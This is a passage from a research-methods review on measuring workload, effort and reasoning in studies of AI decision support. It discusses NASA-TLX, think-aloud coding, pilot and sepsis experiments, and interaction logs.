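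How well the task went can also affect the rating. People who do badly may remember the work as harder than it was, so it is risky to conclude that a high workload caused their mistakes. Asking for quick ratings during the task avoids some of these problems, but it interrupts people and adds to their work.

#### No agreed size for a meaningful difference

Suppose one design scores 40 and another 45, and the difference is statistically significant. Nobody has established whether five points is enough to matter to the people using the tool.

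Averages from earlier studies help only a little. Babaei and colleagues cite a review of 556 papers in which scores averaged 42, and another in which they ranged from about 6 to 89, depending on the task and the people. In two of the samples, people only waited and still scored 12 and 15, so even low scores are hard to interpret.

Researchers can make differences in effort scores easier to interpret by including a version of the task that everyone would recognise as harder. If doubling the number of flats raises scores by ten points, they can compare a five-point difference between two designs with that increase.

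#### Whether it detects harder tasks

Babaei and colleagues also tested whether NASA-TLX can detect a harder task. Participants typed using only the space bar, pressing it when the group of letters they wanted lit up. Each group stayed lit for one second for some participants and half a second for the others. The faster version took about twice as many steps per letter (11.8 against 5.6), but participants rated it slightly less demanding, with an average Raw TLX score of 48 against 52. That difference was well within chance. A newer workload questionnaire also failed to distinguish the two versions.

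This result is weaker than it looks. The steps in the faster version were half as long, but a letter took about 5.9 seconds on average, compared with 5.6 in the slower version, so the "hard" version may not have been much harder. Each participant also rated only one speed and so could not compare the two.

Kuo and colleagues had better results with NASA-TLX when the same people rated several versions of a task. Each of 162 people was given one of three tasks: writing an email based on an attachment, shopping on a mock website, or questioning a chatbot to solve a mystery. Everyone did a plain version, a version with a more complicated task, and a version with a worse interface or worse materials. Both changes raised the scores significantly in all three tasks. This suggests that NASA-TLX can rank versions of a task when people have experienced all of them, but is less dependable when each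 person sees only one.

That is awkward for studies of reasoning support, where it is safer to give each participant only one design because of carry-over between designs. A reasonable compromise is to have all participants first do the same short task without AI and rate its effort, then adjust their later ratings for that baseline.

### Other ways to measure effort

Researchers also use measures that don't depend on a long questionnaire:

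| Measure | What researchers record | What they usually take it to show | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single effort rating | One answer about how much effort the task took | Felt effort | Mood, how well people think they did, what they compare the task with |
| Time on task | Seconds from starting the task to submitting an answer | Invested effort | Reading and typing speed, waiting for the AI, distractions |
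| Secondary task | Speed and errors on a side task, such as pressing a key at each tone | How much mental capacity the main task leaves free | Which task people give priority, and whether both use the same senses |
| Pupil size | The width of the pupil, from an eye tracker | Effort from moment to moment | Room light, screen brightness, excitement, age |
| Other eye measures | Where people look, for how long, and how often they blink | Attention and difficulty in taking something in | Page layout, amount of text, tired eyes |
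| Brain recordings | Electrical activity at the scalp, or blood oxygen near the surface of the brain | Load on attention and memory | Blinking, muscle movement, sleepiness |

**Single ratings** are convenient when people make many decisions, because filling in six scales after each one is tedious. *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* cites research suggesting that one scale can estimate a person's workload well. NASA's manual supports using six scales, reporting that the resulting scores vary much less between people than ratings on a single scale do. The wording of a single question also changes what it measures. "How hard was the task?" is about demand, "How hard did you try?" is about invested effort, and "How tiring was it?" is about felt effort.

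**Time on task** is easy to record, but people who take longer aren't always thinking harder. In the word puzzles Benk and Miller used, people exploring the evidence took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than people given a plain recommendation. They presumably spent some of that extra time thinking and some clicking and reading, but we can't tell how much of each from the total. People can also think harder without taking longer, especially under time pressure.

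**A secondary task** is based on the idea that people have limited mental capacity. If a decision takes up most of it, they will respond more slowly to the tones. But the tones add to the workload, so the method changes what it measures. The choice of side task also matters. Babaei and colleagues explain that drivers can listen to directions more easily than read them, because reading competes with watching the road. Tones might therefore interfere more with a voice assistant than with an equally demanding page of text. Researchers have to track performance on both tasks, because some people will focus on the decision and neglect the tones, while others will do the opposite.

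People can't easily fake **pupil size**. Pupils widen slightly with mental effort, but they respond much more strongly to light. A comparison between a dark chat window and a bright page of charts could therefore show a large difference unrelated to mental effort. Researchers need to match the brightness of the designs and measure each person's pupils at rest.

**Other eye measures** are harder to interpret. A long look at a rent clause could mean that Maya finds it important or that she can't understand it.

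Brain recordings and eye measures can show how workload changes during a task, which a rating given at the end cannot. A recording might show, for instance, that people work hardest when writing to the AI rather than when choosing, but it doesn't show what they are thinking about. Recordings also need special equipment, which rules them out for most online studies, and Kuo and colleagues note that researchers disagree about which bodily signals are most reliable. *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* (2026), a systematic review, proposes guidance for choosing between the methods.

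These measures often disagree. Babaei and colleagues cite several studies in which making a task harder affected some workload measures but not others. In their own experiment, the two questionnaires had a correlation of only 0.23. This could mean that at least one of them measures workload poorly, or that both work but measure different things. Researchers who find a difference in pupil size but none in ratings therefore shouldn't simply discard one of the results.

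### Expected effort, felt effort and time

People often decide whether to use an AI before they know how much work it will save them, so their expectations matter as well. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared expected and actual savings on simple tasks such as adding two numbers, finding a spelling mistake or summarising a paragraph. Their three preregistered studies included 2,691 people in total and used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

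In the main comparison, 600 people read descriptions of tasks and predicted how long each would take and how much effort it would need, both alone and with help. The researchers randomly assigned them to imagine help from either AI or another person. They randomly assigned a separate sample of 1,001 people to do the tasks either alone or with the AI. The effort score was the average of five NASA-TLX questions, each rated from 1 to 7, and excluded physical demand.

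| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Predicted effort | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Actual effort | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

The AI saved people less than a seventh of the time they expected it to save, and that saving could be due to chance. The reduction in effort was about two-thirds of what they expected. The paper calls both gaps illusions, but "illusion" fits the time gap much better than the effort gap, because the tasks did feel easier with the AI.

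The two errors also had different causes. People predicted the time for working alone fairly accurately but badly underestimated the time with AI. They predicted the effort with AI accurately but overestimated how hard the tasks would be without it. Telling people how long it takes to write a prompt might correct the first mistake, but it wouldn't teach them that summarising a paragraph themselves is easier than they expect.

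A study that used only one of these measures would have reached a misleading conclusion. The AI saved almost no time, but participants' effort ratings showed a clear benefit, and they expected it to save a lot of time. The measures are also useful for different practical questions. Expected effort helps predict whether people will start using a tool, felt effort probably affects whether they keep using it, and an employer may care mostly about time.

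Trying the AI didn't correct people's beliefs about whether it saved time. In another of their studies, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with the AI or alone, then let everyone choose whether to use it on two easy tasks. Those who had started with the AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone, and were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Asking users whether a tool saves them time is therefore a poor substitute for timing them.

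In the remaining study, participants who chose to use the AI reported slightly more effort (2.11) than those who chose to work alone (1.99), the opposite of the main result. People may have turned to the AI when they found a task hard, so the comparison with random assignment is a better guide to how the AI affected effort.

The averages also combine very different results for different tasks. The AI saved people about 89 seconds when they wrote a longer product review but slowed them by about 35 seconds when they had to name the colour made by mixing black and white. On the easier half of the tasks, people with the AI were 10 seconds slower overall. Participants in the AI group also had to send at least one prompt, even when they already knew the answer, which makes the AI look slower than it would be for someone who used it selectively. A newer model would probably answer better, but people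 would still spend time typing questions.

People who used the AI found the tasks slightly more mentally demanding than the other sample had predicted, but felt less insecure and annoyed than predicted. These errors roughly cancelled out in the average effort score, which made the predictions look more accurate than they were.

### A chat assistant and a dashboard

Yu and colleagues compared AI with no AI on trivial tasks. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, compared two ways of getting information for more realistic decisions. They assigned 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries to explore the same simulated factory data with either a chat assistant built on GPT-4o or a dashboard with charts and filters.

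Each manager did three tasks, starting with an easy one (finding the day with the lowest energy consumption) and ending with one that required combining many pieces of information. After each task, they filled in the NASA-TLX questionnaire, which the researchers scored as Raw TLX.

| Task | Time with chat | Time with dashboard | Accuracy with chat | Accuracy with dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
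| Easy | 81 seconds | 118 seconds | 93% | 86% |
| Medium | 209 seconds | 181 seconds | 87% | 83% |
| Hard | 380 seconds | 339 seconds | 47% | 50% |

Managers with the chat assistant reported a lower workload overall. The gap was largest on the easy task and less than half as large on the hard one. The difference on the hard task was still significant, although the paper's discussion suggests that the advantage disappeared.

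On the hard task, managers using the chat assistant felt less burdened but were no faster or more accurate. The chat was clearly faster only on the easy task, and the other differences in time could be due to chance. Neither tool was more accurate overall. The lower workload also didn't make managers more willing to act on the chat assistant's information alone. A comparison based only on workload would therefore favor the chat, even though neither tool produced better results on the hard task.

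Figliè and colleagues suggest that a chat is easier to start with because people can ask a question, whereas dashboard users first have to find the right chart. On harder tasks, people need to compare several facts, which stay on the screen together in a dashboard but scroll out of view in a chat. This explanation fits the results, but practice could also explain them. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so by the hard task the dashboard users had already learned where things were.

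Of the 234 people who entered the main part of the study, 43 withdrew before the end, and the researchers excluded others for reasons such as failing attention checks. If frustration led more people to quit with one tool than with another, the average among those who remained would understate that tool's workload.

### Simulated workload ratings

Testing every version of a tool on hundreds of people is expensive, so Kuo and colleagues tried to predict people's workload ratings with simulated users. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, do the same tasks as their 162 participants and fill in NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire. The predictions were closest to the participants' ratings when the researchers told the model to imagine itself as a human and had it actually write the emails, navigate the website and talk to the chatbot.

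With this method, the correlation between the model's ratings and people's reached 0.83 in the chatbot task. But each correlation covers 54 averages spread across all six scales, so part of the agreement could come simply from the model rating the mental effort of talking to a chatbot higher than the physical effort.

The overall scores are a better test. Converted to averages out of 100, they were:

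| Task | Who gave the ratings | Plain version | More complicated task | Worse interface or materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | People | 48 | 53 | 51 |
| Email | Simulated users | 10 | 15 | 19 |
| Shopping | People | 20 | 26 | 33 |
| Shopping | Simulated users | 20 | 31 | 25 |
| Chatbot mystery | People | 46 | 57 | 52 |
| Chatbot mystery | Simulated users | 17 | 23 | 22 |

The simulated users correctly rated every harder version above the plain one. Their scores for the two text-based tasks were far too low, but researchers can partly correct this by rescaling the scores against some human ratings.

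Rescaling simulated users' ratings can't correct them if they are in the wrong order. In the shopping task, people rated the bad interface as harder than the more complicated purchase, but the simulated users' ratings had the opposite order. The website showed product names only when people moved the mouse over a picture, and the model's explanations for its ratings didn't mention this. The order was also reversed in the email task, although the difference between people's ratings of the two versions was small enough to be due to chance. Kuo and colleagues repeated the email task with Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5 and got the same reversal.

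Simulated ratings may therefore be useful for checking whether a change has made a tool worse, before people test it. They are much less useful for deciding which of two different designs is easier to use, which is the question in most of the studies described here. Kuo and colleagues recommend caution with such comparisons and don't propose to replace human participants.

### Effort on the decision and effort on the tool

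In the email task, people's scores rose by a similar amount for very different reasons. Some of the extra work came from sorting through more relevant details, and some came from hunting for facts in badly formatted text full of irrelevant anecdotes. Cognitive load theory, which comes from research on teaching, calls the work of handling relevant details intrinsic load and the work caused by poor presentation extraneous load. A researcher can't tell from a total of 53 or 51 which kind people experienced.

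In studies of decision support, it is useful to distinguish effort spent on the decision from effort spent operating the tool. Maya might spend five minutes working out whether she could live with a forty-minute commute, which is effort on the decision, or five minutes rewording a prompt because the AI keeps leaving out flat C, which is effort on the tool. Both can raise her ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration.

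Timing each step separately gives a rough idea of where the effort goes. Yu and colleagues found that people using the AI spent 48.7 seconds per task on writing prompts and 37.6 on processing the replies. In 41% of cases, people had copied the prompt from the instructions, so much of the writing time probably involved little thought about the task. For an evidence tool, researchers could separate time spent reading evidence from time spent searching for the right tab.

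Another option is to ask participants directly how hard it was to decide and, separately, how hard it was to use the tool. Babaei and colleagues point to existing questionnaires that rate the types of cognitive load separately, though researchers developed these for teaching materials. People may struggle to tell the two kinds of effort apart, especially if they are new to the tool, but practice rounds reduce this problem.

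Effort spent operating the tool is hardest to distinguish from effort spent thinking about the decision when a design asks people to write down their reasoning. When Maya types out why she prefers flat A, she is doing both. Suppose a new version of the tool writes the reasons for her, and her workload score falls from 50 to 35. She may have just typed less, or she may have stopped thinking about why she wants the flat.

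## Following a user's reasoning with think-aloud, interviews and logs

In a think-aloud study, participants say what they are thinking while they work, and researchers record and analyse their speech. Listening to Maya this way might show whether she has stopped thinking about why she wants flat A, which a workload score can't show. Two people can choose the same flat in the same time for very different reasons, and their speech may reveal those reasons.

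### From speech to counts

In a think-aloud session, the researcher asks participants to say whatever goes through their minds, without planning or explaining it. Participants first practise on a sample task. If they fall silent, the researcher gives a short, neutral reminder to keep talking.

The researchers then transcribe the recording and divide it into units, each usually containing one idea. They give each unit a code from a coding scheme, which is a list of categories with definitions and examples. Suppose an AI recommends flat B to Maya:

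| Time | What Maya says | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 0:05 | "It's telling me to take B." | Reads the recommendation |
| 0:12 | "Is there anything wrong with B?" | Checks the recommended option |
| 0:40 | "Forty minutes each way. I could read on the train." | Weighs a drawback |
| 1:10 | "Fine, B." | Decides |

Counting the codes shows that she weighed only one drawback. Their order shows that she started from the AI's answer and then looked for problems with it, which is backward reasoning. If she had first said how far she was willing to travel and then compared all three flats, she would have been reasoning forward, even if she still chose B. Researchers should define forward and backward reasoning in writing before they start coding. Otherwise, a coder who expects recommendations to cause backward reasoning may read it into any ambiguous remark.

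Two people should code at least some of the transcripts independently. The share of units on which they agree can be misleading, because they will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers often report kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 80% of units and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. If one code is so common that they would agree on 70% by chance, the same 80% gives a kappa of only 0.33. A low kappa often means the code definitions are vague, in which case the coders need to revise them and code again.

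Talkative people produce more units, so counting how many participants showed a pattern is usually better than counting how often it occurred. Units from the same person are also not independent, so the sample size is still eight when eight people make 400 remarks.

### Whether talking changes thinking

The main theoretical case for think-aloud comes from Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*. In their model, short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to at a given moment, and thinking aloud puts some of them into words. They distinguish three levels:

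- Level 1: People say thoughts that are already in words.
- Level 2: People translate other thoughts, such as images, into words. This may slow them down slightly, but it brings no new information to mind.
- Level 3: People select certain thoughts to report, or explain them. This can change their thinking, because they have to look for information they would not otherwise have considered.

If Maya says "forty minutes, too far", she is reporting a thought. If the researcher then asks why, she may work out how many hours a year she would lose, and may base her decision on that number. Asking for reasons can also push people toward the option that is easiest to justify.

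MeasuringU, a user-research firm, has turned the three levels into a coding scheme for usability tests. Researchers can use such a scheme to check how much of what they recorded was explanation.

The model also predicts what people will leave out. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head can report the intermediate results, but someone who adds 3 and 4 has none to report. Practice makes more steps automatic, so an experienced pilot who immediately recognises a good airport may have little to say.

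*Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies by Fox, Ericsson and Best found no evidence that asking people to think aloud changes their behaviour. Ericsson was testing his own theory, though 94 studies are a lot of evidence. The bigger problem is that an average effect near zero could result from gains on some tasks cancelling out losses on others.

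In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) gave 24 students four tasks and compared thinking aloud with working silently. Thinking aloud lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points when students added three-digit numbers in their heads, and raised it by 20 points when they chose between two gambles. It had no reliable effect on anagrams or visual puzzles, and average accuracy over the four tasks did not change significantly.

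The loss in mental addition fits the theory, since people have to remember partial sums while they talk. The gain with gambles is harder to explain. Each gamble was just a probability and a payoff, such as a 32% chance of $6.90, and the researchers asked people to say their thoughts, not explain them. This was also the task most like choosing between flats. But each result compares six people thinking aloud with six others working silently, so differences in ability may explain part of it.

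The effect may also depend on the participants. Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes*, found that thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on a test of visual patterns. In other experiments, describing a face or a similar image made people worse at recognising it later. Ericsson (2002) replied that those experiments had not let people express their thoughts freely. His defence of the theory is fair, but many studies of AI support don't follow the strict procedure either.

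Thinking aloud probably has little effect on accuracy in most tasks, but researchers can't reliably predict the exceptions from theory. Russo and colleagues conclude that researchers should check for an effect in their own task. The simplest way to do this is to include a group that works silently.

### Coding hundreds of recordings

Traditional think-aloud studies often had only a few participants because coding by hand takes so long. Wurgaft and colleagues automated most of the work. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Software checked every 20 seconds whether participants were talking enough and reminded them if they were not.

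A speech-recognition model transcribed the recordings. A language model then turned each transcript into a diagram of the calculations the person tried, in order. A program checked the diagrams for errors such as impossible results.

Two of the researchers coded 50 attempts by hand, which took each more than eight hours on average. At that pace, coding all 4,947 usable attempts would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, coded them all in under two hours for $74. None of the seven models they tested agreed with the researchers as much as the researchers agreed with each other, though the best came close. Current models would presumably do better.

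People solved 20% of the problems that required division and 59% of the others. The diagrams showed, as scores alone could not, that 47% of those who failed a problem requiring division had never tried to divide. They had overlooked the operation, which calls for a different kind of help than getting the division wrong.

Another 60 people played without being asked to talk. They solved 53% of their problems, while people thinking aloud solved 49% of the same problems, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.067). People thinking aloud also took about seven seconds (6%) longer per problem. The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that talking slowed people down without changing how they reasoned.

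The researchers discarded about a fifth of the recordings because they contained nothing relevant to the task, which weakens the comparison. If people tend to go quiet when a problem is very easy or very hard, the remaining attempts are not typical.

The Game of 24 is also unusually easy to code because every step is a calculation that a program can check. Coding a pilot's remark about the weather means judging whether it was a reason for a decision or just an observation, which no program can check. Researchers who want to use a model for such judgements should first compare its codes with human ones on their own coding scheme.

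### Four ways to help a pilot choose an airport

The study by Zhang and colleagues shows what speech can add to a controlled comparison. They asked 32 professional pilots to decide where to land when they could not reach their destination. The pilots sat at a flight simulator with a tablet beside it, and each used one of four versions of a support system, with eight pilots per version:

- **No AI:** The tablet showed a map and a table of nearby airports, with weather, runways, flying time and remaining fuel.
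- **Recommendations:** In an emergency, the system also ranked the airports and recommended up to three. Yellow and red highlights marked criteria that an airport barely met or failed, and pilots could edit the criteria.
- **Continuous support:** The highlights appeared during normal flight too, so that pilots could prepare for an emergency. The system adjusted them when one occurred but never recommended an airport.
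- **Both:** Pilots had continuous support during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

The "AI" was a scoring formula that the researchers tuned by hand. The results concern the form of the support rather than the abilities of a particular model, so they are less likely to go out of date.

Every pilot faced the same three emergencies in the same order. In the first, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva. The system favoured Paris Charles de Gaulle, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose it.

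Next, a passenger had a heart attack between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The system favoured Casablanca. The researchers expected pilots to resist this, because four pilots in an earlier focus group had preferred Faro or a return to Tenerife. But 31 of the 32 chose Casablanca, including nearly everyone who worked without AI. In the recordings, fourteen pilots said they would generally prefer Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer.

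In the last emergency, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but did not account for the other flights that would divert there. In the real incident behind the scenario, Hanover had filled up.

#### How the codes separated forward from backward reasoning

Two researchers independently coded four transcripts, one from each version. They produced 269 detailed codes and merged them into 18 groups. The first author coded the other 28 transcripts, so most of the coding depends on one person's judgement. The researchers then arranged the codes for each of the 96 decisions chronologically and checked the screen recordings where the speech was unclear.

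The coders looked at where each pilot's options came from and what the pilot did with them. A pilot who started with the recommended airport and asked whether anything was wrong with it was reasoning backward. A pilot who already had a plan and used the recommendation to confirm it was reasoning forward. Both might say "Casablanca looks good", so the coders needed to know what came before that remark.

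After the engine failure, all eight pilots with recommendations considered the airports at the top of the table, and only two also came up with their own. With continuous support, three considered the airports at the top and six came up with their own. The order of the table may explain part of this difference, because one version listed the best-rated airports first and the other listed the nearest first.

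Six of the eight pilots with both kinds of support used the recommendation to confirm their own idea during the medical emergency, compared with two of the eight who had only recommendations. Several had already picked Casablanca during normal flight in case something urgent happened.

Preparation helped less in the other emergencies. Pilots spent several minutes dealing with the failed engine while the aircraft flew on. Before the Hamburg closure, pilots had mostly prepared to land quickly, but they needed an airport near Hamburg. Zhang and colleagues also warn that pilots may have used strategies without mentioning them, so the counts could be too low.

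#### The crowded airport

The study used Hanover to test overreliance. Before the emergencies, the researchers told pilots that the system considered only what was in the table and encouraged them to consider other factors too. If a pilot brought up traffic, the researchers said that Hanover was running out of capacity.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
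|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The researchers compared each AI version only with the version without AI, using one-sided tests. Only the result for recommendations was significant (p = 0.02), and a simple correction for the three comparisons would raise that to 0.06.

The researchers did not test the AI versions against each other. Six pilots overlooked the traffic with recommendations alone, and three did with both recommendations and continuous support. The same kind of test gives a one-sided p of about 0.16 for this difference, so it is compatible with chance. The study therefore provides some evidence that recommendations made pilots overlook the traffic, but only weak evidence that continuous support reduced this effect.

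The pilots' reasons weaken the main result a little further. Two pilots without AI avoided Hanover for reasons unrelated to traffic, such as Berlin being closer. Five of eight pilots without AI thought of something the system had left out, compared with two of eight with recommendations, and this difference is also compatible with chance (one-sided p about 0.16). However, a pilot who silently judged the traffic manageable would count as never having considered it.

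The recordings also suggest why continuous support didn't fully prevent the mistake. The system highlighted slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin. Many pilots said that the runways were fine but found the red hard to ignore. One looked more closely at Hanover for that reason, which shows that a design can steer people toward an answer without recommending one.

#### Decision times and interviews

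After the engine failure, pilots decided 85 seconds faster with recommendations than without AI, 99 seconds faster with continuous support, and 119 seconds faster with both. In the medical emergency, pilots with both decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone. The 85-second and 82-second differences were significant only at the looser 10% level that the researchers also accepted. Decision times did not differ reliably after the Hamburg closure, which involved no time pressure.

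Recommendations alone were never reliably faster than continuous support. Based on the transcripts, this may be because pilots who had not prepared needed time to check the advice. But timing started only when pilots opened the system or switched it to emergency mode, so it left out the time that pilots with continuous support had already spent studying the airports. Pilots also talked throughout, which may have affected some versions more than others.

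In interviews afterwards, 30 of the 32 pilots said the system's greatest benefit was a quick overview of a lot of information. The version without AI also provided this. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. All the pilots accepted the highlights, although seven stressed that the highlights had to make sense.

Seventeen pilots wanted to know exactly what the displayed figures covered, such as whether the flying time included the approach. Far fewer asked how the AI had reached its recommendation. A researcher who tested only different explanations of the AI would have missed the pilots' main question.

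The simulation differed from real flying in important ways. Pilots worked alone instead of in pairs, so they had no colleague who might have mentioned the traffic at Hanover. They also lacked some of their usual tools.

### Eight kinds of information for treating sepsis

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a separate study from their experiment with 228 physicians, Sivaraman and colleagues looked more closely at how individual pieces of AI information enter a doctor's reasoning. They began by observing six intensive care teams on morning rounds and interviewing some of the doctors. Doctors mostly wanted help with complicated patients, whose treatment varied a lot between doctors, so the researchers chose such patients for the next stage.

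They then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud over a video call while planning treatment for four real, anonymised patients. Each physician had a different AI display for three of the patients and no AI for the fourth. The AI found similar past patients and used them to produce eight kinds of information:

- features that the patient shared with similar patients
- features that were unusual
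- the risk of an outcome, such as death
- whether that risk differed between treatments
- how often doctors had chosen a treatment
- whether most doctors had agreed on one treatment
- the mention of a possible treatment
- a recommended treatment

At least two researchers coded each transcript. They marked each hypothesis, uncertainty and plan, and used the screen recordings to note what information the physician was looking at. They also recorded what the information seemed to do and whether the physician kept the idea. They sorted the resulting 544 codes into eleven patterns:

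| Pattern | What the physician did | Information that often came before it |
|---|---|---|
| Considering alternatives | Thought about a treatment the AI had mentioned | Any mention of a treatment |
| Inspiration | Started a new line of reasoning after a surprise | Predictions or treatments |
| Second-guessing | Doubted their own plan | Few doctors had chosen it, or risks differed |
| Resolving contradictions | Looked for evidence to explain conflicting signs | Unusual features |
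| Uncertainty calibration | Decided how much more information to gather | A moderate risk |
| Confirmation | Became surer of an existing view | Almost any information that agreed with it |
| Acceptance | Adopted the AI's plan before forming one | A recommendation or a consensus |
| Justified rejection | Disagreed, and found reasons for a different plan | A recommendation or a consensus |
| Adaptation | Changed the timing or strength of the AI's plan | A recommendation |
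| Plan preference | Chose between plans already under consideration | Differences in risk, or a consensus |
| Acknowledging equipoise | Concluded that several plans were reasonable | No difference in risk, or no consensus |

The usual accept-or-reject measures of reliance would capture only a few of these. The AI flagged one patient's history of heart valve disease as unusual, and that history might be a reason to give less fluid. But a recent scan had found no valve disease. The flag prompted four of the five physicians who saw it to look for more evidence, and they concluded that the old problem had resolved and the patient could tolerate more fluid. Someone who saw only their final decisions might think they had ignored the flag.

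In the larger sepsis experiment, doctors who received poor advice often chose a treatment one step away from it. This may be partly because they were adapting the AI's plan to suit the patient, although neither study tested this.

The study did not measure whether decisions improved, so it can't show which patterns are desirable. Each display also combined several kinds of information, and only five or six physicians saw a given display for a given patient. The patterns are best treated as hypotheses to test in larger experiments.

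Another problem is that the researchers asked physicians to think out loud and "explain to me how you are reasoning", as if to a trainee. By Ericsson and Simon's standard, this is a request for explanation. Doctors often explain cases to trainees, so this probably came naturally, but it may have made their reasoning more careful than usual and patterns such as justified rejection more common.

### What interviews and logs add

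Interviewing people after the task doesn't disturb their decisions and works well for learning what they valued or found confusing, but it is a poor way to reconstruct their reasoning. Russo and colleagues also asked students to recall their thoughts immediately after each problem, sometimes with a replay of their eye movements. On every task, students forgot a substantial amount or reported thoughts they hadn't mentioned while thinking aloud. Recall at the end of a 90-minute session is unlikely to be better.

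Ericsson and Simon explain that a general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" invites people to theorize about themselves. A leading question is no better, because people can answer "yes" without remembering anything. Asking about a particular moment is safer. A researcher could show Maya the point in the recording where she read the note about the rent clause and ask what she remembers thinking, instead of asking how the AI influenced her.

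Interaction logs record what people do with a tool, such as what they open, type and change. Logging doesn't interrupt participants, and it takes little effort even with large samples. Its main weakness is that an action can have many explanations. For example, a participant who leaves a document open for five minutes may be reading it or may have stepped away.

Researchers can design a task to make its logs more informative. In Quan and Chin's *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026), people clicked to reveal facts one at a time before choosing between two options. They could take notes and ask an AI to summarise them, either as a main point or with the details preserved. Because every fact required a click, the log showed how much people had seen when they stopped.

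In two experiments with 54 people each, those who got detailed summaries explored more. Those who got the main point seemed less likely to keep searching for too long, but this was only a tendency. Clicking to see each fact took more work than reading an ordinary list, so people may search differently in real life.

### Combining the evidence

A mixed-methods study combines numbers with material such as speech and interviews. Researchers can use a few think-aloud sessions to improve an experiment before running it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) planned to test how AI explanations help people check factual claims. They first watched five people do the task. After three sessions, they saw that people often read the evidence and ignored the AI, because they could judge the claims without it.

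The researchers therefore changed the question from whether a claim was true to whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. They also added a five-minute limit, then ran the experiment with 208 people. The change made the experiment a better test of how people evaluate an AI's answer, but less informative about how much they would use the AI if they were free to ignore it. The early sessions suggested that they would not use it much.

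In the main experiment, participants also described how they had decided. Many tried to guess how reliable the sources were, although the researchers had removed the sources' names. Counting how often people opened the evidence would not have shown this.

Researchers can also collect all the data at once and line it up by time, as in the pilots' study with speech and screen recordings. They can then see what was on the screen when a pilot made a remark, and whether the decision followed from that remark.

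#### When the measures disagree

Suppose Maya says in an interview that the AI's note about the rent clause made no difference to her, but the log shows that she opened the lease ten seconds after reading the note and then wrote to the landlord. She may have forgotten the note, or may have been planning to check the lease anyway.

The log is the best evidence of what she did and when. What she said while deciding is better evidence of her thoughts than what she remembers later. But researchers need a randomised comparison to establish that the note caused her to open the lease.

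In the sepsis study, every AI display for one patient mentioned diuretics, which are drugs that remove excess fluid. Physicians gave differing accounts of whether the AI had influenced them, but 12 of the 19 who saw the displays considered diuretics, compared with one of the six who had no AI. The groups are small, and the difference could be chance (one-sided p about 0.06). Even so, a comparison like this can detect an influence that people don't notice or don't admit.

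Sometimes both measures are right. A designer needs to know that about half of the pilots liked or wanted recommendations, and that the recommendations may have led some of them to a crowded airport.

Choosing the main measure in advance is especially important when a study collects so many kinds of evidence. Researchers should also report the cases where the other measures support a different conclusion.

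### When think-aloud is a poor choice

Think-aloud is poorly suited to studies where small time differences matter. The slowdown in the Game of 24 was nearly as large as the average time AI saved people in Yu and colleagues' study of simple tasks. Talking might also take longer with one design than another, in which case the delay would not cancel out in the comparison.

Thinking aloud is also risky when people have to hold a lot in memory, as the results for mental addition show. A pilot listening to air traffic control cannot safely narrate at the same time. For the same reason, talking can raise workload ratings. It also interferes with any design in which people write or speak to the AI. People may have little to say about quick visual judgements, such as recognising a face.

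In studies of reasoning support, thinking aloud may shrink the difference between designs. If it makes people more careful, those with a plain recommendation get some of the benefit that the other design was supposed to provide. Reicherts and colleagues decided against think-aloud in their investment study.

Researchers can often avoid these problems by using two samples. Most participants decide silently, and the researchers use their results to compare accuracy, time and effort. A smaller group thinks aloud, with participants randomly assigned to the same designs. If the two groups' decisions and logs look much alike, the think-aloud transcripts are a reasonable guide to how the silent participants reasoned.

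## Measuring integration with the user's thinking and new insight

Integration means that the AI's input builds on the user's own reasoning, and new insight means that it raises something relevant the user had not thought of. Input can have either one without the other. A comment that repeats Maya's own view of flat A fits her reasoning but tells her nothing new. A suggestion that she buy a houseboat would be new but unconnected to anything she has in mind.

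### Four signs of integration

Researchers can't observe integration directly, but they can look for signs of it:

| Sign | What researchers can record | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| The input arrives while the person is still forming a view | What the person has written or decided by then | Some people have made up their minds after a minute and others after ten |
| It refers to the person's reasons | Which of those reasons each comment addresses | A comment can appear next to a reason without addressing it |
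| It changes the plan | Options, amounts or conditions that differ afterwards | People also change their plans after a second look without AI |
| The decision still feels like the person's own | Ratings of ownership and control | People can feel in control of the work without feeling that the result is theirs |

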